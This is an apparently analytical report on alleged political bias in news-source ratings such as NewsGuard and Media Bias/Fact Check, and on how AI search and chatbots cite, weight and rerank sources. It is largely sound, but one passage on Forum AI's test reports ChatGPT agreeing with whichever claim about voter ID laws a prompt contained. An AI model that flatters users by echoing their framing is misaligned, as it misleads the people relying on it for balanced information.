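Agreement among raters doesn't rule out a shared bias. If every rater took ten points off each right-leaning outlet, their scores would still correlate, and the shared deduction might even make them correlate more closely. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that any bias common to all the schemes would carry over into the combined score. The schemes are also not fully independent, since Media Bias/Fact Check counts failed fact-checks against an outlet. Some of the ratings in the combined score measure lack of bias rather than accuracy, so an outlet with strong opinions could score lower even if it got its facts right.

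### Ratings by people from both parties

Researchers can test for bias among experts by asking other people to rate the sources. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) analysed 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US presidential election. Twitter suspended conservative users more often, but those users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. The difference in sharing remained when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the sites' quality, and even when only Republicans did. A policy against misinformation could therefore penalise more conservatives than liberals even if it treated both groups the same way.

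The magazine Reason discusses the objection that the definition of misinformation may be biased. Balanced panels partly answer this objection, because liberal experts did not set the standard. But Epstein and colleagues found that people in such panels tend to distrust any site they haven't heard of, which could lower the ratings of small partisan outlets regardless of their accuracy. The result also concerns large groups of sites, so it can't show whether NewsGuard treated Newsmax fairly.

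Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used Community Notes instead of outlet ratings. A note needs support from users who usually disagree. Notes had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on X. The true difference could be smaller or larger, because volunteers choose which posts to examine and one side may post more than the other. Still, two different methods that give conservatives a say both find a difference in the same direction, so the raters' politics are unlikely to explain the whole gap in the ratings.

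### The case against the raters

The Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative group that monitors the press, has analyzed NewsGuard's scores by political leaning more than once. Vazquez (2021), in *NewsGuard Ratings System Heavily Skews in Favor of Left-Wing Outlets*, reported a strong tilt toward the left. Vazquez (2023), in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, found that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. An outlet loses the same 25 points if it fails two of NewsGuard's criteria, correcting errors and separating news from opinion. The second criterion depends heavily on an analyst's judgment.

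The MRC found an even larger gap at Ad Fontes. *OpenAI Chatbot CAUGHT Touting Legacy Media*, published on the MRC's own news site, NewsBusters, reports that left-leaning outlets averaged 64 there and right-leaning ones 32. In October 2026 the group extended its complaint to news aggregators. Moon (2026) argues in *Apple & Google News Feature Outlets Favored by Ad Fontes, NewsGuard Ratings* that neither service offers balanced coverage. An overlap between featured outlets and highly rated ones doesn't show that Apple or Google used the ratings, since editors, algorithms and raters may all favour large, well-known newsrooms.

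In June 2026, the conservative news site Free Beacon published a more specific challenge, *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*. It reports that NewsGuard gives 44.5 points out of 100 to both China Daily, which the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda department runs, and the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The Daily Wire gets only five points more, while One America News Network gets 22.5, Newsmax 20 and The Federalist 17.5.

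NewsGuard scores China Daily 24.5 points higher than Newsmax, and 22 of those points come from its most heavily weighted criterion. NewsGuard decided that Newsmax publishes enough seriously misleading material to fail that criterion and that China Daily doesn't. Yet NewsGuard notes that China Daily has denied considerable evidence of human rights violations against the Uyghurs. Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, told the Free Beacon that such claims were not frequent enough for the site to fail, and that analysts don't rank false claims by significance. A site can therefore keep the 22 points despite occasionally denying grave abuses, but lose them for often publishing lesser falsehoods.

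Skibinski also conceded that China's control of information may let false stories there go undetected, because NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it. He thinks this rule is far better than guessing. The rule is reasonable for one country's press, but it makes comparisons between countries unreliable, because a government that suppresses evidence can raise its own newspapers' scores.

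The Free Beacon, which published the article, has a stake in the dispute because NewsGuard rates it too. Its score is 80, and it lost 12.5 points for mishandling opinion because, according to NewsGuard, it advances a conservative perspective through its selection and framing of stories without disclosing that perspective. An outlet's politics clearly enter the rating here, though a left-wing site that hid its views should lose the same points, and The New York Times lost them too. NewsGuard had also accused the Free Beacon of making a false claim about a voter registration project. When the site produced web pages that supported its story, NewsGuard deleted the accusation without admitting an error. The accusation hadn't affected the score.

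The Free Beacon adds that between 2015 and 2022, 20 of NewsGuard's executives and advisers donated to Democratic candidates and six to Republicans. Donations can't show that anyone rated an outlet unfairly, but most people would worry if the numbers were reversed and the complaint came from the left.

### NewsGuard's reply

Skibinski accused the Free Beacon of "cherry-picking". He argued that Newsmax scored below a Chinese state outlet because Newsmax had published many false or misleading claims, and that its politics couldn't be the reason because many other conservative outlets have good scores. Fox News scores 20 points above MSNBC, its left-leaning rival.

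Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission challenged NewsGuard's ratings. In its response to a letter from him, NewsGuard (2024) said that the Washington Examiner outscored The New York Times, and that it rated Fox News, the New York Post, The Daily Caller, The Western Journal and dozens of other conservative brands as credible. It also said that its list of recommended sites for advertisers included more conservative sites than liberal ones. Outside researchers who examined NewsGuard's database found no bias against conservative outlets, according to Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets*.

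These examples show that a conservative outlet can earn a good score, which would be hard to explain if NewsGuard punished all conservative opinions. They don't rule out a smaller average penalty for right-leaning outlets. The examples also depend on when the scores were taken. In September 2022, Fox News had a score of 57, just below the line for a credible site, while The New York Times had 100. The researchers quoted by the Complexity Science Hub advise against sorting sites into trustworthy and untrustworthy because small revisions can move an outlet across the line.

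An AI company that admitted only sites with 60 points or more would exclude both China Daily and Newsmax, so it wouldn't matter which scored higher. If it used the scores as weights, it would trust China Daily more than twice as much as Newsmax. Skibinski says the question hasn't come up, because AI companies license only NewsGuard's data on Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources, not its ratings of American sites. That is hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's 2023 description of how its ratings shaped Bing Chat's responses. Microsoft and Anthropic told the Free Beacon that they don't use NewsGuard data to train their models.

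### Which outlets AI answers cite

AI systems tend to cite left-leaning outlets whether or not a rater is involved. Yang analysed 366,000 citations from spring 2025 and broke down the news citations by company. Nearly all the news citations not counted in the first two columns went to centrist outlets.

| Company | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | High-quality, among outlets with a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
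| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

Yang measured leaning from the sharing habits of more than 1.5 million Twitter users whose accounts researchers had matched to American voter records. An outlet shared mostly by Democrats counts as left-leaning. This measure puts The New York Times and CNN in the centre, which the MRC would probably dispute. It also counts Spain's El País, The Hindu and the Chinese portal Sina as left-leaning, presumably because the few Americans who share them are mostly Democrats. The left-leaning share therefore includes many foreign outlets that have little to do with American politics. Most of the questions in the data weren't political, and political subjects did not measurably change the mix of sources.

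Yang found that neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets measurably affected users' satisfaction. The finding is based on 1,534 cases in which a person compared two answers that both cited news and picked a winner. The statistical model estimates how features of an answer, such as its length and the share of its news citations that go to left-leaning or high-quality outlets, affect its chance of being chosen. Longer answers did better. The answers cited so few right-leaning outlets that the test could hardly have detected a preference for them, but it gives no reason to expect that competition for users will correct a slant in either direction.

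An experiment offers one explanation for the slant. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected news articles from 2024 labeled left or right and had language models choose which to cite. The models cited left-leaning sources notably more often than did conventional retrieval programs, which match words or meanings. In controlled tests, the models preferred outlets known to be left-leaning, not left-leaning content. They were poor at guessing an article's politics from its text but almost perfect at guessing an outlet's politics from its name.

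That doesn't prove that the models favour an outlet because it is left-leaning, since a model may have learned only that The New York Times has a good reputation. But Yang and Menczer's audit suggests that reputation among experts doesn't fully explain the ratings, because most of the models they tested rated left-leaning sites higher than the expert scores would justify.

### Two comparisons with ordinary search

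*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI services with Google and Bing, using 55,936 queries. The AI services were neither more politically neutral nor more credible than the traditional engines. Gemini frequently cited far-left sources, and Grok was the least neutral overall. However, 82% of Grok's responses and 38% of Gemini's cited no website, so those two results rest on fewer citations than the number of queries suggests.

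For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries through Google in 2024 and 2025, across 243 countries. Compared with ordinary search results, AI Overviews cited significantly fewer left-leaning sources, more centrist and right-leaning ones, and more sources with low credibility.

This conflicts with Dai and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because the two studies made different comparisons. Dai and colleagues had models choose from a fixed set of articles and compared them with simple retrieval programs. Aral and colleagues compared AI Overviews with Google's own ranking, which earlier audits had found to favour left-leaning outlets. An AI Overview could therefore lean left, but less so than the links below it.

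Both studies of search engines measured leaning and credibility with Media Bias/Fact Check, one of the schemes whose fairness is disputed. If that site unfairly marks down right-leaning outlets, an AI system that starts to cite more of them will also appear to become less credible. Yang's quality figures come from Lin and colleagues' combined score, which has the same weakness. Critics who claim that chatbots favour the left must also trust somebody's list of which outlets are on the left. A person can accept a scheme's grades for leaning and reject its grades for reliability without contradiction, but people on both sides tend to cite whichever grades suit them.

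Few of the sites that AI systems cite have any rating. Of the 83,533 sites in Yang's data, only 1,283 (about 1.5%) had a quality score. These were popular sites, but they received only about 7% of all citations. Zhang and colleagues found that roughly 2% of their 124,287 sites were news sites, and Media Bias/Fact Check covers only news. Claims about bias in AI sources therefore leave out most of what the systems cite, including company pages, government sites and social media, any of which can be politically slanted.

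Some of the slant may have no political cause. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a summary of the six-chatbot test by Suzgun and colleagues, attributes the mix of citations to engineering and legal considerations. In Britain, the BBC's refusal to let ChatGPT use its work left more room for the Guardian among ChatGPT's citations, which could happen even if nobody at OpenAI preferred the Guardian's politics.

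### Slanted sources and slanted answers

An AI system can cite only The Guardian and still give both sides of an argument fairly, or cite Reuters three times and argue for one party. The US rules for federal purchases are mainly about what a model writes, so counting its citations wouldn't show whether it complies.

In June 2026, The Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) tested answers directly by asking six models more than two dozen questions on subjects such as the death penalty and taxes on the wealthy. A reporter sorted the arguments in each answer into left and right. The Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, whose model did worst. The shares below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

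| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones, even though its developer, the right-wing social network Gab, says it built the model on Christian values and conservative principles. A developer's stated politics evidently do not determine a model's answers, and choosing different newspapers for the model to cite might not change them much either.

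The Post limited each answer to 30 words, which left little room for a second view. Anthropic objected that people don't normally use Claude that way, and OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the results. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers under the same rule. The Decoder argues that on some of the questions the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so a one-sided answer may be more accurate. That could apply to questions of fact, but hardly to GPT-5.5's endorsement of abolishing the US electoral college.

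Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI systems, put 3,136 prompts about the news to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and scored answers and sources separately. According to its *Introducing NewsBench*, published in May 2026, almost a quarter of the responses failed its neutrality test. ChatGPT's failures leaned left 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's five times, while Grok's leaned right four times as often as left. These ratios count only the failures, so a model that seldom failed could still have a high ratio.

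Claude had the best average score for source quality, but its directional failures on election questions all leaned left, and 41% of its answers contained at least one factual error. Good sources evidently did not ensure balance or accuracy. On foreign policy, 35% of responses cited at least one state-controlled outlet, such as Global Times or RT, and ChatGPT cited Global Times on the treatment of the Uyghurs. Citing such outlets is concerning even if the sentence that relies on them favours neither American party.

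In one pair of prompts from its neutrality test, Forum AI asked about the claim that voter ID laws protect democracy and then about the claim that they threaten it. Claude and Gemini discussed both without endorsing either. ChatGPT agreed with whichever claim the prompt contained, and Grok took the right-wing position both times. ChatGPT's fault here was its readiness to agree with the user, which a count of left-wing and right-wing answers would not detect.

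Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, after adjusting it until it agreed with a bipartisan group of experts 86% of the time. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked to see the underlying data and said it trains Claude to treat opposing views equally. Grok leaned left in the Post's test and right in Forum AI's. The two tests used different questions, formats and graders, so a single test can't establish which way a model leans in general.

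Sources can also affect what an answer leaves out, so a reader may miss something important even when every sentence is neutral. Fox News asked three chatbots for the latest developments about Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, shortly after reporting on offensive posts from an old Reddit account of his. Gemini mentioned only "scrutiny" of his online past and cited a CNN video. ChatGPT raised the posts but gave few details, and its first source was behind a local newspaper's paywall. Claude missed the new report, while Grok credited it, according to the MRC. This was one question about a story that Fox had broken, so it is weak evidence of a general bias.

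### Three meanings of neutrality

People who call for neutral sources may want any of three things. The first is for left-leaning and right-leaning outlets to get the same number of citations, and the MRC's complaint about averages assumes something like this. The second, which NewsGuard defends, is for equally reliable outlets to have the same chance of being cited, whatever their politics. The third is for citations to match what the public reads, which is the standard people use when they object that ChatGPT never cites the BBC, Britain's most popular news source.

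In a hypothetical set of 100 news outlets, 50 lean left and 50 lean right. A perfectly fair test finds that 40 of the left-leaning outlets and 20 of the right-leaning ones are reliable. The public does 45% of its news reading at left-leaning outlets and 55% at right-leaning ones. The argument would be the same if the labels were swapped. An AI system makes 600 citations and cites only reliable outlets.

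| Meaning of neutrality | Citations to the left | Citations to the right | For each reliable left-leaning outlet | For each reliable right-leaning outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal standards | 400 | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Equal shares | 300 | 300 | 7.5 | 15 |
| What the public reads | 270 | 330 | 6.75 | 16.5 |

To reach equal shares, the system has to either cite each reliable right-leaning outlet twice as often as an equally reliable left-leaning one or admit 20 right-leaning outlets that failed the test. Both options abandon equal standards. If *L* left-leaning and *R* right-leaning outlets are reliable, equal standards give the left a share of *L* ÷ (*L* + *R*). That share is one half only when *L* and *R* are equal, and it matches public reading only if readers divide in the same proportion.

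Now suppose that 30 outlets on each side are reliable, but a biased rater wrongly passes ten on the left and wrongly fails ten on the right. That rater also ends up with 40 and 20, and the system again gives 400 citations to the left and 200 to the right. The MRC's studies only count scores or citations, so they can't distinguish the two cases. A better test would give analysts articles from both sides with the same kinds of error and the outlets' names removed, then check whether they deducted the same points.

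In Yang's data, Perplexity's models cited left-leaning outlets about 20 times as often as right-leaning ones, and OpenAI's models cited them nearly 50 times as often. Foreign newspapers and publishers' decisions to block crawlers may account for some of that gap. A difference in reliability could easily explain a ratio of two to one, but it is hard to believe that it explains the rest of a gap this large.

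## Does weighting or restricting sources make answers better?

Even a perfectly fair source rating can make an AI system's answers worse. A rule that keeps out a hoax may also keep out the only page with the right information. Whether answers improve depends on both the rating and how the system uses it.

### Four ways to use a rating

A developer can exclude low-rated sources, multiply a document's relevance by its source's reliability, add the two together, or show the rating to the model and let it decide. With relevance and reliability both on a scale from 0 to 1, the first three work like this:

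**Exclude: keep the document only if reliability ≥ the cut-off**

**Multiply: score = relevance × reliability**

**Add: score = α × relevance + (1 − α) × reliability**

The number α (alpha) sets how much relevance counts. Li and Zubiaga (2025) tried values between 0.3 and 0.8 in *RAVE* and chose 0.6. The reliability figure can come from a rater or, as in truth discovery, from how often sources agree.

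Suppose someone asks when the fish-processing plant in a small Icelandic town will close. A search finds four documents, and the system passes the two with the highest scores to the model. The cut-off for exclusion is 0.6, and all the figures are invented.

| Document | Relevance | Reliability | Exclude | Multiply | Add, α = 0.6 | Add, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local resident's blog | 0.90 | 0.40 | out | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
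| Hoax site | 0.85 | 0.20 | out | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| National newspaper | 0.70 | 0.90 | in | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Government statistics page | 0.60 | 0.95 | in | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Suppose first that the newspaper gives the correct date and the blogger has it wrong. Ranking by relevance alone would give the model the blog and the hoax, but not the correct date. All the methods in the table include the newspaper, although addition with α at 0.8 also includes the mistaken blog.

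The blogger might instead work at the plant and be the only one who has the date, while the newspaper story is about closures in general. In that case, exclusion, multiplication and addition with α at 0.6 all give the model two reputable pages that don't contain the answer. Only addition with α at 0.8 supplies the blog and leaves out the hoax. The scores are the same in both cases because neither relevance nor reliability measures whether a page contains the right date.

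Multiplying relevance by reliability can work almost like a ban on low-rated sources. A blog with a reliability of 0.4 can't score above 0.4, however well it matches the question, so a newspaper page with a reliability of 0.9 beats it once the page's relevance reaches 0.45. Under addition, the newspaper's higher rating makes up for a fixed gap in relevance, about 0.33 when α is 0.6 and 0.13 when α is 0.8. But addition can also promote reputable pages that are barely on the subject. With α at 0.6, a page with a relevance of 0.2 and perfect reliability scores 0.52, ahead of a page with 0.5 for both, which scores 0.50. Multiplication reverses the order, with scores of 0.20 and 0.25.

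The fourth method is to pass on all four documents with their ratings attached. A good model could then give the blogger's date and warn that it comes from one resident. Earlier models were not good at this. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) reports that ChatGPT showed limited sensitivity to credibility labels in its prompt, so the researchers trained models on about 15,000 labeled examples. But they based the labels on how well each document matched the question, which is closer to relevance than to a source's record.

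A system can also decline to answer. *Structured Relevance Assessment for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Garg, Raj and D, 2025) describes a system that replies "Unknown" when neither the best document's score nor the model's own confidence reaches a threshold. This might not help with the fish plant, since the newspaper has a high score of 0.78 but doesn't contain the date. Models also don't readily decline on their own. When Schuster and colleagues offered "Can't be answered" as a third option for two conflicting tables, most of their 13 models gave it little probability, even though nothing in the tables could settle the conflict.

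### Reranking 120 health documents

In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tested source weighting on 120 health documents, ten of which contained false or misleading medical claims and closely matched the test questions. For each of ten questions, on subjects such as vaccine safety and antibiotic resistance, the system took the 15 documents most similar to the question, multiplied each similarity score by a weight for the type of source, and kept the top five. The researchers set the weights by judgement.

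| Source type | Weight |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

Precision, the share of the five documents that were relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share that were misleading fell only from 0.32 to 0.28. The 50 places in the ten lists therefore held 12 more relevant documents but only two fewer misleading ones, so reranking mostly displaced off-topic pages. This is surprising, because the weights contain no information about topic. The reputable documents in this small collection may have been on topic more often.

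The number of misleading documents fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. In both cases where it rose, a question about cancer screening and one about the effectiveness of treatments, the top five contained two misleading documents instead of one. The researchers suggest that the weights pushed down harmless documents from low-rated sources, which let misleading ones move up.

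The test conditions were favourable because every misleading document was honestly labelled as AI-generated or user-generated, which a propagandist would avoid. With only ten questions, the researchers did no significance testing and call the results exploratory. They measured only which documents the system retrieved and had no model write answers, so the experiment can't show whether answers improved.

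Weighting raised precision substantially only when the highest and lowest weights were far apart. On four of the questions, a gap of 0.25 raised precision from 0.50 to 0.55, while a gap of 0.65 raised it to 0.80. Widening the gap to 0.89 brought no further gain. The further apart the weights are, the more multiplying by them resembles a ban on the lowest-weighted sources.

Li and Zubiaga's additive formula made less difference, though they used it for a different task, deciding whether a statement is checkable. They measured F1, which combines the share of a system's positive results that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. On tweets about Covid-19, adding relevance and credibility scores to the retrieved text raised F1 from 84.9% to 85.7%. But in their main comparison, taking the search engine's top three results did equally well.

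### An archive against the open web

The Icelandic evaluation of Evrópuvefur is more informative because people read the finished answers. Evrópuvefur's archive mode strictly restricted sources, while its web mode had only the list of preferred domains as guidance. Between early May and the start of July 2026, the five student reviewers made 551 assessments of 449 answers. They flagged sources and marked each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as factual accuracy and good Icelandic.

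Reviewers flagged sources in 35% of the web answers, placing 87 flags for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. The web answers they reviewed contained 1,088 citations, so they objected to about one in ten. In their comments, they most often complained about partisan outlets, opinion pieces, and second-hand reports where the original was available. They flagged Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster openly opposed to EU membership, more than any other outlet. The web mode cited it in 30 answers and RÚV in none, although 62% of Icelanders with an opinion consider RÚV politically independent and only 15% say the same of Útvarp Saga.

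The archive, which ended in 2013, contained no such outlets, but about 70% of the answers based on it included a statement that it lacked enough material. Reviewers assessed both versions' answers to 179 questions. The web version answered 82 that the archive version did not, while the reverse was true of eight. The archive version did worst on questions about arguments in the current debate, where reviewers judged in 59% of assessments that it hadn't answered the question.

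Einarsson and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy when both the archive and web answers addressed the question. Reviewers judged archive answers factually accurate in 89% of these assessments and web answers in 85%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But they considered archive answers publishable with minor edits 87% of the time, compared with 72% for web answers.

These percentages allow a rough calculation of the trade between trust and coverage.

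| Out of 100 assessments | Archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed the question accurately | 43 | 78 |
| Addressed the question inaccurately | 5 | 14 |
| Did not address the question | 52 | 9 |

The web columns add up to 101 because of rounding. If an unanswered question counts as zero, the archive is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good. That could be true of advice on drug doses, but it is harder to argue for questions about the history of Iceland's talks with the EU, because a reader who gets no answer will probably ask another chatbot.

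Web answers with a flagged source were not measurably worse at addressing the question or avoiding invented facts. But reviewers would have published only 47% of them with minor edits, compared with 81% of those without one. The reviewers could see the sources while marking, so they may have been reacting to the citations rather than the text.

The evaluation has other weaknesses. Only 82 answers had more than one reviewer, and two reviewers independently flagged a source in just six of them. The reviewers also knew whether an answer came from the archive or the web, and Einarsson and colleagues accept that people with a background in EU affairs might seem to favour the EU.

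The list of preferred domains raised the listed sites' share of citations only from 12% to 21%, and it made almost no difference to the political make-up of the cited outlets' audiences. Nobody reviewed those citations, so it is unknown whether citing the listed sites more often improved the answers.

Einarsson and colleagues, who are wary of approved lists, add that people disagree about what makes a source trustworthy and that it isn't obvious an AI provider should decide. They propose that public services measure and disclose how trustworthy their cited sources are, with the remedy left to public debate. They do suggest one modest change, letting the web search use Evrópuvefur's own articles. They had kept these off the list for the test, and reviewers noticed several times that Evrópuvefur had a better article than the page the model cited.

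### Fact-checking with the fact-checks supplied

The strongest result in favour of selected sources comes from political fact-checking. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims that PolitiFact had already checked. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six verdicts, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say that they lacked information. The main comparison used 6,137 claims and measured F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged so that rare verdicts counted as much as common ones.

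Standard models that relied on what they had learned in training scored only about 0.1 to 0.3, and models that reasoned step by step did slightly better at best. Web search added 0.50 to the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.35 to that of GPT-4o mini, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search and hardly ever cited a page. When each model was given summaries from a curated database, scores rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o without web search reached 0.90. GPT-4o with web search gained only 0.16 from the summaries, because search had already provided most of the improvement.

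The database consisted of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, each ending with PolitiFact's verdict. When a model received six summaries, the one about the claim in question was among them 98% of the time. The model then only had to recognise it and copy the verdict, which the researchers also used as the correct answer. The result is therefore little evidence of how well a model would do with good newspapers that had not already judged the claim.

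The study by DeVerna and colleagues shows that models will use the right document if they get it, and that web search often failed to supply it. PolitiFact's articles were online, yet the two OpenAI search models linked to the matching one in fewer than half of their answers. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may search better. But DeVerna and colleagues note that most of the claims they tested were old, and no database of fact-checks can cover a claim a politician made this morning.

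The two studies differ mainly in coverage. PolitiFact's database had the relevant article for nearly every question, while the Icelandic archive had enough material for only about half. A restricted set of sources can produce excellent answers to the questions it covers, so an institution that wants to use one should first find out how many of its users' questions it covers. The institution could also search the archive first and use the web only when the archive lacks enough material, which would keep many of the archive's better answers without leaving the other questions unanswered.

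### Sources that nobody has rated

The default weight for unrated sources affects most of the sites that AI systems cite. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave unknown sources a weight of 0.35 and user-generated content 0.40. With those weights, a good hospital's leaflet would rank below an equally relevant post on a patients' forum if the system failed to identify the leaflet's source.

A low default weight can also keep a source from ever being tested. One experiment adjusted the weights after each question, according to whether the retrieved documents had been useful. Government sources rose from 0.90 to almost 1. Unknown sources stayed at 0.35 because none reached the top five, so the system had no evidence for changing their weights. A developer could avoid this by occasionally letting an unrated page through and checking whether it is useful.

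Human reviewers can also judge unknown sources harshly. One Icelandic reviewer flagged a news site after finding little about it on Google, but added that all its information seemed correct. Garg and colleagues offer a sensible alternative. They grade sources from A (highly reliable) to E (unreliable) and reserve F for sources that nobody can judge. A separate grade for unknown sources would let a system examine an unknown page more closely without assuming it is unreliable. Their test can't show whether this works, because it didn't compare answers with and without the grades.

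Asking a language model to fill gaps in source ratings is quick but not very dependable. *CrediBench* (2025) reports that models without web search declined to rate between 20% and 40% of domains, usually because they had too little information about them. With web search, they declined to rate only about 5%.

Judging a site by what it publishes seems to work better than asking a language model to rate it from memory. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a system that rates a site without being given its name. The system checks each article against Google results and looks for propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines. It gives articles from the latest year full weight, those from the year before half, and those from two years before a third. The test covered 60 sites, half launched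 after the system's language model came out and half established sites with only new articles included. The system matched Media Bias/Fact Check's rating of low, medium or high credibility 92% of the time, compared with about 56% for GPT-5.5 rating the same sites from its own knowledge.

The comparison favours the new system, which had learned from 240 other sites how Media Bias/Fact Check rates sites, while GPT-5.5 had no such training. Success also means matching one rater's opinions, including any bias in them. The system can also misjudge a site when it has few articles from it. The researchers had only one Fox News article, which was neutral and accurate, so the system rated Fox highly credible, whereas Media Bias/Fact Check rates it low. None of the errors the researchers examined involved a site with eight or more articles. A one-page site about a single harbour would never have that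 many, though a new local newspaper would within a week or two.

### Local outlets and other languages

Small outlets are at a disadvantage even before anyone applies a rating. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared the citations of seven AI systems with web traffic to news sites in 77 countries. Citations were 1.23 to 2.08 times as concentrated as traffic, on a standard index that rises when a few outlets dominate. The difference was largest in countries where readers had been spread over many owners. If raters review the biggest outlets first and unrated outlets get a low default rating, weighting will probably concentrate citations further.

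Carragher also found that AI systems tended to cite a country's state-controlled media more often when the question was in that country's language. Ratings could help by lowering the weight of state propaganda outlets, but the raters would have to cover that language. If they had reviewed none of its independent newspapers, a low default rating for unreviewed sources would push those newspapers down along with the propaganda.

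Reranking programs favor some languages over others. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026) gave a system Wikipedia passages in 13 languages and looked at which five it selected for each question. Well over half were in English or the language of the question, although useful passages existed in many other languages. For a question about who plays the blue lady in the film *The Fifth Element*, the passage with the answer was in another language and ranked tenth, so the model never received it and made up an answer.

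To estimate the loss in accuracy, Wang and colleagues had the model answer separately from each language's passages and kept the best result. With one Llama model, the average score for reproducing the correct answer rose from 48.9 to 63.6 out of 100. No real system could do quite so well, because it wouldn't know in advance which language would give the best answer. Every passage came from Wikipedia, so differences between outlets can't explain the gap.

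The model that writes the answer may then add its own preference. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) found in *Linguistic Nepotism* that six models answering English questions preferred to cite English documents, sometimes over more relevant ones in other languages.

Multiplying relevance by weight combines these disadvantages. Suppose a Norwegian fisheries report deserves a relevance of 0.8 for an Icelandic question, but the program gives it 0.6 because of its language. With the default weight of 0.35, it scores 0.21, whereas a fair relevance score and a weight of 0.9 would have given it 0.72. Correcting only the weight would bring it to 0.54, so a developer needs to check the relevance scores as well. People can also have difficulty with sources in other languages. Some Icelandic reviewers flagged sources as hard to verify because they were in neither Icelandic nor English.

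### Different weights for different subjects

The weights in the health study make sense for vaccines, but they would be a poor guide to the closure of the fish plant, which the local paper may have covered in detail and peer-reviewed journals will not have covered at all. Schuster and colleagues reject any universal ranking of sources. They cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found an individual, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, more credible on atomic submarines than a newspaper, the Soviet *Pravda*. They also warn that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible about their own situation than the official account.

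A developer could therefore give each source a separate weight for each subject, but this would take a lot of work. NewsGuard rates more than 35,000 sources, so ten subjects would require over 350,000 grades, many of them based on only a handful of articles. Weighting types of source would take far less work, since eight types and ten subjects need only 80 weights. But a careful newspaper would then get the same weight as a careless one, and ratings are supposed to distinguish between them.

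The system would also have to decide what each question is about. The European Commission's page would deserve a very high weight if the Icelandic voter's question about fishing grounds were treated as a legal question, but a lower one if it were treated as a political question, because the Commission would have a role in any talks.

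## Can outlets and propagandists game the ratings and the retrieval?

A publisher that wants a better rating can change its website without making its journalism more accurate. A propagandist can ignore the ratings and fill the web with pages for AI systems to find. A defence against one may do little against the other, because a publisher wants to keep its name, while a propagandist can abandon a website and start another.

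### Points for disclosure

Four of NewsGuard's nine criteria, worth 25 of the 100 points, concern transparency about who owns the site, who runs it, who writes for it and which content is advertising. A site can meet all four by publishing information about itself. Stating its point of view can also earn it points for handling opinion responsibly. The Detroit weekly Metro Times reached 100 points after it disclosed its liberal agenda in its About section, according to NewsGuard's *More Than 2,100 Websites Improve their Journalism Trust Practices* (2022). Before its rating was public, a left-leaning newsletter gained 25 points by disclosing its owner and progressive outlook and adding writer biographies.

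Other criteria are harder to meet this way. Under the rules NewsGuard last updated in April 2026, a site gets no credit for a corrections policy alone. It must normally publish at least one correction a year, and it can fail if it corrects errors only because of NewsGuard's review. But one token correction a year might be enough for a site whose serious errors nobody has noticed.

Disclosure can still raise a poor site's score considerably. The imaginary outlet that scored 60 despite failing the two most heavily weighted criteria would score only 22.5 if it disclosed nothing and mixed news with opinion. Meeting the four transparency criteria would raise its score to 47.5, and separating opinion from news and stating its political outlook would raise it to 60, even if it published as many falsehoods as before.

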